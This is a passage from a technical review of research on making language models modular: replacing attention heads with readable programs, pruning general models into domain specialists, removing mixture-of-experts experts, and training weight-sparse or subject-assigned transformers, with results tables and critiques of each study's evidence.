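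For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole library more than doubled the average score. The good fit therefore comes more from searching hundreds of candidates than from Claude's analysis of each head. Claude's own explanations of TinyLlama heads were mostly wrong, with an average IoU of 0.28.

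This partly helps someone building modules, because if a few general programs fit many heads, there is less code to read and check. Many of the programs that score well are also very simple, and a large group mostly attends to the first token. But a program picked from a library because its pattern matches a head's may have nothing to do with why the head has that pattern, so it could match on children's stories and differ on legal contracts.

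### Replacement in the running model

Hayes and colleagues therefore put the programs into the models, where each program's pattern replaces the one the head would have computed. They start with the heads whose programs fit best and measure perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and rises as predictions get worse.

Replacing 25% of heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which is an increase in loss of about 0.15. That may not be negligible, because in the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a similar increase was equivalent to losing much of the training compute. The perplexity test also used TinyStories, the same dataset that supplied the examples from which Claude wrote the programs.

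Results looked better on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, where the models did about as well with 30–40% of their heads replaced as before. But each set had only 200 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, chance alone moves the score by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a small decline.

A model may also keep working because the replaced heads did little to begin with. To check this, the researchers deleted the same heads in the same order. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did equally well until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice questions, programs and deletion gave nearly the same results for the first third of heads in TinyLlama and the first half in GPT-2.

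Hayes and colleagues think many of the heads they replaced first are attention sinks, which direct most of their attention to the first token and contribute little to the output. A one-line program, "attend to the first token", can imitate such heads, so starting with the heads that programs fit best tends to replace the least useful ones first. The programs' real advantage appears later, when they replace heads that the model needs, but they fit those heads less well.

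Another comparison gave each head a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose more than tenfold within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. Deletion is the fairer comparison for judging the right programs, because a wrong pattern adds misleading information to the model and a deleted head adds none. If the model could have done without a head, replacing it successfully is no evidence that anyone has understood what it does.

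### The parts that stay neural

An attention head determines which tokens to attend to and what information to move from them. The program replaces only the first part. The head's value and output weights still determine what information moves and how it affects later layers, which the program doesn't describe. For example, a program can show that a head attends from each verb to its subject, but not whether it moves the subject's number, gender or meaning.

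The share of the model that becomes readable is also small. In a layer of GPT-2, the query and key weights, which produce the attention patterns, make up a sixth of the weights in the large matrices. The value and output weights make up another sixth, and the MLP makes up the remaining two thirds. Using programs to produce the attention patterns for a quarter of the heads therefore replaces about 4% of these weights. Even perfect programs for every head would leave five sixths of the weights unchanged.

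The programs take plain text as input, so anyone can test them without running the rest of the model, which is one property a module needs. This probably also limits them, because a program has to work out from the raw text whatever the earlier layers had worked out for the head.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to describe what an attention head outputs as well as which tokens it attends to. They split the outputs of GPT-2's heads into features with sparse autoencoders, then use the weights to find rules for when each feature is active. Some rules promote a feature. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". Others suppress a feature, so "Montreal" followed by "speaks" would count against "English". When both kinds apply, the result can depend on which pattern occurs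 more often. Anyone who only looks at texts where a feature is active can easily miss the suppressing rules.

Around 100 rules of the first kind described most features well, although the fit was worse in later layers. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of 144 heads, so 100 rules per feature would make 1.44 million, which is a lot to read. The rules predict only whether a feature is active, and they were tested by comparing its strongest activations with texts where it was off. A replacement for the head would also have to predict how strongly each feature is active.

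### Running time

Hayes and colleagues report no running times, so their work doesn't show that readable programs make a model cheaper to run. Some of their programs may well be slower than the heads they replace. A head computes its pattern with a few matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, while a Python program may have to analyse the sentence's grammar first.

Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) did measure speed in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, using attention patterns that don't depend on the text. They picked the heads whose patterns varied least from one text to another and replaced each pattern with its average. Two lists of numbers describe the result, one for how much attention each position gets and one for how much each distance gets. As with the Python programs, the neural network still computes the values. They made the replacement halfway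 through training so the rest of the model could adapt.

| Model | Heads replaced | Speed of later training steps | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 25% | 1.056 times | +0.77% |
| 124 million parameters | 50% | 1.119 times | +2.49% |
| 1 billion parameters | 25% | 1.068 times | +0.51% |
| 1 billion parameters | 50% | 1.167 times | +2.03% |

These savings are small, even though the method skips calculating a quarter or half of all attention patterns, because the model still has to combine the values and run the MLPs. They also required custom GPU code and depend on long inputs. Reading long prompts in large batches was 9–12% faster. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on short film reviews, each step took 58 milliseconds with 25% of heads replaced, compared with 50 for the ordinary model. They did not time how fast the model generates text token by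 token, which is much of what a deployed language model does.

Retraining made a large difference to quality. Replacing 25% of the heads after training had finished raised perplexity by 8.2%, about ten times as much as replacing them halfway through training. This supports Barnes's suggestion that developers should replace the parts they understand and retrain the rest around them. But retraining changes the other components, so people would need to recheck any labels or programs they had already written for those.

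Deletion was again a strong alternative to fixing patterns. In the small model, deleting the heads with the least effect on the loss gave lower perplexity than fixing the patterns of the least variable heads. In the larger model, the two methods were almost equal. Fixed patterns did better on a test of recall, in which Li and colleagues trained the small models to look up values in a list of eight pairs, then tested them on 64 pairs. The model with fixed patterns answered correctly 54% of the time. The ordinary model and the models with deleted heads each did so less than 30% of the time, so deletion did little or no harm. Perplexity alone would not have revealed the advantage of fixed patterns, so anyone who swaps or removes components has to test the specific skill the module is meant to have.

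## Cutting a specialist model out of a general one

Readable programs have so far replaced only small parts of language models. Developers who mainly want a smaller model can instead prune a general one, deleting components and usually retraining the rest, or distil it into a smaller network. Both methods can produce a specialist model for one domain without anyone learning how it works, so the specialist is no easier to inspect than the general model.

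Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) compared the two methods in *On the creation of narrow AI*. They note that the best systems in any domain are currently general ones, so a coding assistant also stores facts about Roman history and home cooking. They studied when developers can train a narrow model directly and, where that fails, how to extract one from a general model.

### Skills that are hard to learn alone

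Training only on the domain of interest can fail if the skill depends on simpler skills that the training data doesn't teach separately. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task in which a model computes the parity of some of the bits in an input. Parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input starts with control bits, which select the later task bits that count. In a small version of the task, the first control bit selects the first two task bits and the second selects the last two.

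| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The task is simple when one control bit is on and composite when both are on. The answer to a composite task is the parity of all the selected bits.

The main experiment had four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit selected four task bits, so the composite task required computing the parity of 16 task bits. The network had to learn from examples which bits counted. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still does no better than guessing.

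Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite task. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

The simple tasks probably help by breaking the search into steps. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, and once a network can compute the four small parities, the composite answer is the parity of those four results. The effect of depth fits this explanation. Networks with two hidden layers can combine in the second layer what they computed in the first, and they learned the composite task much faster than networks with one. Of the two-layer networks, 27 succeeded, compared with 19 of the one-layer networks.

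If valuable skills have this structure, a model trained only on examples of the final skill might train for a very long time without learning it, while a model trained more broadly would learn it along the way. To get some specialists, developers would then have to train a general model and cut the specialist out of it.

Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is on real tasks. Parity gives no credit for a partly correct solution, whereas a translator who knows half the vocabulary does better than one who knows none. The researchers also point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Their training mixture contained the four skills that make up the composite task and nothing irrelevant, so the result shows that prerequisites matter, but not that a coding model has to learn unrelated subjects such as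 cooking. A developer who knew the prerequisites could put them in the training data, but nobody has such a list for most real skills. This is perhaps the best argument for starting from a general model.

### Scoring components for deletion

Pruning for a domain requires a measure of how much each component matters there. Michaud and colleagues delete a component g, such as a neuron with all its incoming and outgoing weights, and measure how the loss L changes on examples from the domain:

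s_g = | average of (L with g − L without g) |

This is the ablation score. They rank the components by it and delete the lowest-scoring ones until the model is as small as they want. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the change counts, so a component that makes the model worse at the domain can score as high as one that makes it better.

Computing the score directly takes a separate test for each component, which is too slow for a language model. The faster estimate uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight θᵢ. Deleting a component moves each of its weights from θᵢ to zero, a step of −θᵢ, so the change in loss is roughly the slope times the step:

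ŝ_g = | Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |

Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and −2, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.02. The estimate is |0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.02 × 2|, or 0.01. One gradient calculation gives the estimate for every component, but it treats each slope as constant all the way to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the estimates for neurons agreed fairly well with the true scores (a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale). For entries of the running vector, the correlation was 0.05, so the estimates were almost useless.

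Both scores also consider one deletion at a time, so the ranking may remove a neuron and its spare copy together.

A developer can prepare a network for pruning by training it further with a penalty on its weights, known as the group lasso. Training then minimises L + λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and

R = Σ_g √( Σ θᵢ² )

The inner sum runs over the weights of one component and the outer sum over all components. Take two neurons with two weights each. If the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. If they are (3, 4) and (0, 0), the penalty is 5. The penalty therefore pushes training to concentrate the weights in a few components and zero out the others, which a developer can then delete.

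Michaud and colleagues pruned parity networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, aiming to keep only one. Some neurons mattered to both tasks. When the researchers pruned a network as far as they could while still being able to restore the wanted task, a little training often partly restored the unwanted one too. How entangled the tasks were depended heavily on the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted task permanently. After training the networks further on the wanted task with the group lasso, the researchers could prune more neurons and could no longer restore the unwanted task at any level of pruning.

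### Pruning compared with distillation

They then compared four ways of making a small network for part of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The specialist had to recognise only even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of all digits. Pruning it, with or without the group lasso, took fewer training examples for a given size than distilling it or training a new network. Only heavy pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. That is about a hundredth of the original number, though telling even digits apart is an easy task.

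For language models, the narrow task was to predict the next token in Python files. Michaud and colleagues deleted up to 95% of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, along with many entries of the model's running vector, and retrained what remained on Python. Deletion alone raised the loss quickly, but retraining recovered much of the performance. Preparing the model with the group lasso made it easier to prune but took more training than it saved. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models predicted Python better than models trained from scratch or distilled from Llama-3.1-8B.

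The comparison with distillation gives the pruned models an advantage, because they kept some of what Llama-3.2-1B had learned in its original training, while the distilled students started with untrained weights. The comparison also doesn't count the data used for that original training. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier research which found that students learn considerably better from distillation if they are pretrained first. They also didn't adjust the training settings to each model's size, and they describe the result as tentative.

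The choice of test may have further disadvantaged distillation. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pretraining helps most on text unlike the training data, improving perplexity by up to 8.9%, compared with at most 4.3% on text similar to it. One weak teacher made students slightly worse on familiar text but better on unfamiliar text. Michaud and colleagues measured only Python, so they would have missed such benefits. It is also unknown whether their pruning removed abilities outside Python, which is part of making a model narrow.

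Distillation looks more competitive when the student model is already capable. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) covers chemistry, physics and multilingual tasks. Its method trains a specialist on questions and answers, uses the specialist to generate written reasoning, and trains the general model Qwen3-8B on the results. One distilled model scored 29.5, 92.8 and 34.2 on three measures of the kinds of task it was trained for. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 25.4, 92.5 and 33.8 without any such training. Only the first difference is large, and the bigger model might well have scored higher with the same training. The distilled model is no smaller than the original Qwen3-8B, so this method adds a speciality to a small general model instead of cutting one out of a large model.

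Adding a speciality can damage other abilities too. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) tries to limit the damage by using a specialised copy of the student's starting model as the teacher, and keeping the teacher's predictions close to the starting model's before the student learns from them.

### Deleting components at random

Michaud and colleagues also deleted randomly chosen components from Llama-3.2-1B. Before retraining, this was worse than deleting the components with the lowest scores, but the difference disappeared as retraining went on. In one comparison, both versions had lost half their neurons and a fifth of the entries in their running vector. When the version pruned by score had returned to the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version was at 1.301.

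If the model had kept its knowledge of Python in a separate set of neurons, random deletion should have destroyed half of that set, while deletion by score should have spared it. The result suggests that no such set exists, or at least that it can't be found with these scores. *DRPruning* (2024) gives similar evidence from an older Llama model. Pruning with different random seeds removed different parts but made no significant difference to perplexity. The neurons that remain after pruning and retraining are therefore weak evidence of where a skill was in the original model.

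Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, seem to contradict this. They pruned Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and code, each at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored each MLP neuron by taking its average activation on the target task, subtracting its average on question answering and small talk, and dividing by the standard deviation. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons preserved more of the target skill than deleting random ones, in every model and at every level of pruning.

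But Siam and colleagues made this comparison before retraining, and at that stage Michaud and colleagues also found that the choice of what to prune mattered, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Retraining evidently lets a model make up for a bad choice, but Siam and colleagues did not test this by retraining their randomly pruned models.

The reverse experiment deleted the neurons most specific to the target task. Removing the most specific 10% or so reduced accuracy on mathematics or code to zero, while answers to other kinds of prompt stayed fairly similar. Those neurons are clearly necessary for the skill but far from sufficient, because removing the least specific 35% also does serious harm.

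| Model | Intact | 20% of neurons deleted | Then fine-tuned | 35% deleted | Then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 94.5 | 85.7 | 88.3 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| 1.5B, mathematics | 84.0 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
| 7B, code | 85.4 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| 1.5B, code | 62.8 | 32.9 | 44.5 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

(The figures are percentages of problems solved, in a single run.)

Part of the harm comes from the selectivity measure. Like the rescaling that Yu and colleagues used, it captures only differences between tasks, so it can mark for deletion a neuron that matters to several of them. Heavily pruned models also tended not to stop generating text. With 30% of its neurons deleted, the larger mathematics model repeated itself endlessly on nearly every problem, often after giving the right answer.

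In the table, the pruned larger mathematics model did worse than the intact smaller one. After losing 35% of its neurons, the larger model solved 73.8% of problems and took up 10.6 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller model solved 84.0% and took up 2.9 gigabytes. For code, the pruned model scored higher, at 68.3% to 62.8%. The fine-tuning was brief and used a narrow set of problems, so better retraining might change the result. But a developer who wants a small specialist should first check whether a good one already exists.

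### What pruning removes besides the unwanted skills

Several recent methods skip retraining and instead choose which of the general model's components to keep. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, define a specialist by its language, domain and task, for example summarising legal texts in Korean. They collect documents for each of the three and measure how much a layer's output changes when they remove a neuron. They delete only the neurons that have little effect on the output for any of the three sets, so they keep a neuron that matters for Korean even if it has nothing to do with law.

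Removing a quarter of Llama3-8B's parameters, with a separate version pruned for each of four domains, lowered the average score on tests in those domains from 59.8 to 53.2. On three general tests, the average fell from 64.1 to 51.4. Other pruning methods did far worse without retraining. The general loss was about twice the domain loss, so the method does favour the chosen domain, but the specialists still did worse on average than the original model in their own domains. The imbalance is also clear in the 70-billion-parameter version, which after pruning scored well above the intact 8-billion-parameter model on the domain tests, at 70.3, but slightly below it on the general tests, at 62.7.

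Average scores don't always show what kind of mistakes a pruned model makes. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) tested pruned Qwen models on commands for household devices. The models lost the specifics of a command before they lost its general intent, so a model could presumably still recognise a request to dim a lamp but choose the wrong lamp. A specialist for such a narrow job would need to be tested on these details. Heavy pruning could also make models refuse too many requests.

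### Removing experts

The best results come from mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a small routing network picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. Deleting experts saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of experts that process each token.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, chose DeepSeek-R1's experts from only 25 examples per domain, each consisting of a problem and the model's own answer. An expert's score is

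score = Σ gₜ · ‖eₜ‖ · (1 − similarity of the vector before and after)

where the sum runs over all tokens, g is the weight the routing network gives the expert and ‖e‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. The last factor gives more weight to tokens whose vectors the experts change most.

They kept the 128 experts with the highest scores in each layer and did no retraining. With experts chosen separately for each domain, the reduced model averaged 66.6 across eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model and 17.4 for 128 random experts. Half the model was apparently unnecessary for any one domain, but the scores outside that domain show that the unnecessary half differed between domains.

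| Experts chosen for | Contest mathematics | Programming | Science | Medicine | Operating-system tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |

Each pruned model loses almost nothing in its own domain and a lot elsewhere, as a specialist should. The losses are smaller in neighbouring domains, so the science version is still fairly good at medicine. Choosing one set of experts for all the domains together gave an average of 61.5. Going down to 64 experts per layer reduced the average for the separate specialists to 45.2. DeepSeek-V3, a related model that doesn't write out long chains of reasoning, lost less under such heavy pruning, falling from 54.1 to 49.2.

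*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) scores each expert by averaging g · ‖e‖ over only the tokens for which the routing network picked that expert. Suppose one expert contributes 0.1 on each of 1,000 tokens and another contributes 2 on each of 20. The totals are 100 and 40, so a method that adds up contributions ranks the first expert higher. The averages are 0.1 and 2, so REAP keeps the second, which is used less often but contributes more each time.

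Removing half the experts this way from Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, lowered its average on programming tests from 63.6% to 61.9%. The average for Kimi-K2, a general model with about a trillion parameters, fell from 63.1% to 62.4%. Kimi-K2's scores fell further on other tests, from 78.0% to 64.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 35.5% to 16.4% on conversations that require several rounds of tool use. The reduced models are specialists of a sort, but the reduced Kimi-K2 still has more than 500 billion parameters.

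A specialist model's performance depends heavily on the text used to choose its experts. When Lasby and colleagues chose experts with general web text instead of code, programming scores fell sharply, in several cases to zero. Dong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 solved no contest mathematics or programming problems when its experts were chosen with web text. For unusual tasks, a standard selection may be no better than chance. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) studied a Qwen model with 512 experts per layer on the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A REAP selection of 384 experts left out 24.9% of the routing network's choices on these puzzles, and a random selection would leave out 25%. A smaller selection that swapped out experts seldom used on the puzzles scored 58.4% compared with 52.0%, though the difference was within the margin of error.

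A pruned model's good score on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma-4-26B, with half its experts removed, kept 91.6% of its score on a programming test but only 7.3% of its score on contest mathematics, even with 64 attempts per problem.

The experts in these studies look more like modules than anything else in this section, but the boundaries between experts don't match the boundaries between skills very well. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored single neurons inside the experts of six models and picked the top 6.25% for each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%, compared with about 6% for random choices.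 So neurons do specialise by domain, but the experts where one domain's neurons are concentrated also contain neurons for other domains. When Zhou and colleagues pruned a quarter of the neurons across experts, the models retained 91–98% of their performance on a mixture of domains.

The sharp difference between good and random choices here is compatible with the finding that random pruning works in Llama. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Lasby and colleagues retrained their models after removing experts, so nobody knows how much of the gap retraining would close. A mixture-of-experts model also learns from the start to use only a few experts at a time, so its knowledge has more chance to separate than in a model that runs all its neurons on every token.

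### Many circuits or one algorithm

How small a specialist can be may depend on what general models have learned. Michaud and colleagues end with two possibilities. The first is that a general model may have acquired separate circuits for particular kinds of task, and seems general because it has so many of them. A developer could then, in principle, transfer the circuits for one domain into a much smaller specialist that is as capable there as the parent, although superposition would make this a hard engineering problem.

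Alternatively, the model's intelligence may come mostly from a single algorithm that it applies to everything. If so, a strong specialist would need the whole algorithm. A developer could remove facts about Roman history and cooking, but the part that solves hard problems would stay about as big as in the general model. Making narrow AI as strong as general AI could then be very difficult.

Removing experts from DeepSeek-R1 gives each view some support. Dong and colleagues deleted only the experts that ranked in the top half for one domain but not for the others. Scores in that domain fell by 7 to 12 points, while scores in the other domains changed by little more than 2 points in either direction. At least some of the model's ability is therefore specific to a domain, but the losses were modest, so most of it must lie in experts that several domains use. Dong and colleagues suspect that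 these shared experts handle general reasoning, which would agree with the shared workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude.

A mixture of the two seems more likely than either extreme, with a shared core that every specialist must copy and smaller parts that only some need. A specialist therefore can't be smaller than the core. The language models described here lost little performance in their own domain when half their experts were removed, but most lost a good deal more beyond that point, whereas the digit network shrank a hundredfold. This is weak evidence for a large core, because a better pruning method might remove more, and Michaud and colleagues say theirs was simple. Success would be stronger evidence than failure, because it would be hard to argue that a parent relied on one large algorithm if a specialist a hundredth its size matched it on hard and unfamiliar problems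 in the domain.

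## Training models with separable parts from the start

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills in separate parts, but developers can change the training. The Discrete Transformer did this for small tasks on lists of numbers, and other designs apply the same idea to language models by restricting the weights, the updates or the route from input to output. The resulting parts may be readable, specialised, removable or able to run with little compute. A part is removable if deleting it takes away its ability and leaves the model's other abilities intact. No design so far has all four properties.

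### Setting most weights to zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) trains small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. An ordinary network can spread one feature over hundreds of entries of the running vector. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can't read a feature spread that widely, so training has to keep each feature in a few entries.

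The training differs from the usual kind mainly in that, after each update, the program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The program also keeps only about a quarter of the activation values at each point. Most of the models have eight layers, and all were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models.

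To test whether the skills had separated, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. They then added a switch to every node, meaning every neuron, attention channel, and entry that a component reads or writes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value on ordinary text. In a second round of training, they adjusted the switches to find the smallest circuit, or set of nodes left on, with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token.

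The researchers measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model with the same pretraining loss. Switching off only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task. The circuits are therefore sufficient and necessary for their tasks, at least when the other nodes are held at their average values.

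A person can check every step of the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value there produces a double mark, and a negative value produces a single one.

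Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. Two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so it closes only one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, then found that the full model does make it on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. The researchers also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Reading the circuit had shown them where to look for errors, a benefit that supporters of readable modules hope for.

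Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The circuits aren't isolated from the rest of the model either. The two neurons and two attention channels that close strings have 41 edges, 32 of which connect to something outside the circuit. Holding the other nodes at their averages is also a mild test. In early experiments, circuits did much worse when those nodes took values from other texts. The six pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found for predicting "her" also did worse under a harsher test.

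These circuits are readable and specialised, and they come closer to this report's definition of a module than most parts found in ordinary models. But their tasks are tiny, and a programmer could replace the string circuit with a line or two of code.

### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If cost rises in proportion, the sparse equivalent of a dense model that costs $10,000 to train would cost $1 million to $10 million.

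Graphics processors can't easily take advantage of zero weights, because they get most of their speed from units that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights at scattered positions don't form regular blocks, so the fast units either multiply mostly zeros or go unused. During training, the program must also compute updates for all the weights before it can decide which ones to keep. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they argue that sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones even on specially designed hardware.

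Sparsity also makes a model easier to read but less capable. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both readability and capability, because there are more places each connection can go. The researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and even in smaller models, the circuits for harder tasks contain nodes with several functions. They consider it infeasible to train a readable frontier model this way.

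### Bridges to an ordinary model

Sparse models would be more useful if they could explain dense models that already exist. Gao and colleagues tried to do this by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with a bridge before every attention and MLP step. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back.

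Even if the bridges translate accurately at each step, the two models could still compute the next step differently, so the training also runs hybrids of the two. Each hybrid starts the computation in either the dense or the sparse model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Its output must be nearly the same as that of the dense model alone. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP steps, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model performs each step, but training covers only the hybrids that cross over once.

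The researchers tested whether an edit to the sparse model would carry over to the dense model. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then changed one channel in the sparse model to the value it has for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they edited a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less steeply.

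Bridges connect this work to reverse engineering by making the sparse model a readable copy of the dense one, somewhat like the assembly of small models in Barnes's scheme. The hybrid runs test whether the copy can replace the original, but the evidence is limited to two hand-picked channels in a four-layer model. A complete readable copy of a large model would also have to match its ability, and so would need the same 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text that involves deception or refusals, but they have not tried it.

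### Reading single weights

The analysis of circuits for quotation marks and brackets started from tasks that people chose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight can be understood across all the text a model handles. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models, including one that Gao and colleagues had trained. They switched off one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Gemini 3 Flash then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each meant to identify the positions where the weight matters.

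To test a function, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the function said it mattered, and computed

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight off everywhere)

They repeated the calculation with the weight everywhere else to get the inverse. The function's score is either the recovery or one minus the inverse, whichever is smaller.

Suppose that switching a weight off everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If the weight is on only where the function applies, the loss rises by 0.002, so the recovery is 0.8. If the weight is on everywhere else instead, the loss rises by 0.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery (0.8) and one minus the inverse (0.9), so the function scores 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that applied at more than half of all positions failed automatically, because saying that a weight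 always matters does not explain what it does.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Training with sparsity raised the share of readable weights from 1.5% to 9.6% under the strictest test. Pythia-70m's rate fell from 12.0% to 0.4% as the tests got stricter, so most of its descriptions fitted only the text they came from. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these rates.)

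At least 85% of the nonzero weights in either sparse model therefore have no reliable short description. Among the weights that affect the loss most, about a quarter have descriptions that pass in the sparse models. A passing description covers only when a weight matters, but a builder would also need to know what the weight contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply their procedure to dense models once researchers find a better way to divide up the weights.

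### Experts with assigned subjects

Mixture-of-experts models already consist of separate parts, but ordinary training gives those parts no subject. The routing network learns to send each token wherever this lowers the loss, and developers usually add a penalty for uneven use so that no expert sits idle. A common form is

penalty = E · Σ fᵢ · pᵢ

where E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, and pᵢ is its average routing probability. With four experts that each receive a quarter of the tokens, the penalty is 1. If one expert handled all the code and code made up 70% of the text, with the rest split evenly, the penalty would be 4 × (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 2.08. The penalty therefore pushes the model to divide code among several experts, even if a single code expert would be easier to understand or remove. This may help explain why the boundaries between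 experts fit the boundaries between skills so poorly when researchers prune such models.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, gives each expert a subject before training starts. The subjects are language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, and they correspond to four networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. The design starts from a pretrained language model and makes four copies of every layer, one for each expert. In each layer, a router then picks one copy to process each token.

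The training has three stages. In the first, each expert learns from a small set of worked answers in which each part is labelled with the kind of thinking it involves, so the logic expert trains on logical steps and the social expert on reasoning about people. In the second, the experts stay fixed while the router learns to choose among them. In the third, the whole model trains on a large collection of ordinary instructions without labels. The experts largely keep their subjects during this last stage even though nothing forces them to, probably because the router already sends them the matching tokens.

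Ablation supports the experts' labels. Removing the logic expert greatly lowers scores on mathematics tests, while removing the social expert does little harm to them. Users can also steer the model by excluding or favouring an expert. The complete model performs about as well as, or better than, comparable models without assigned subjects, so specialisation doesn't seem to reduce its performance much.

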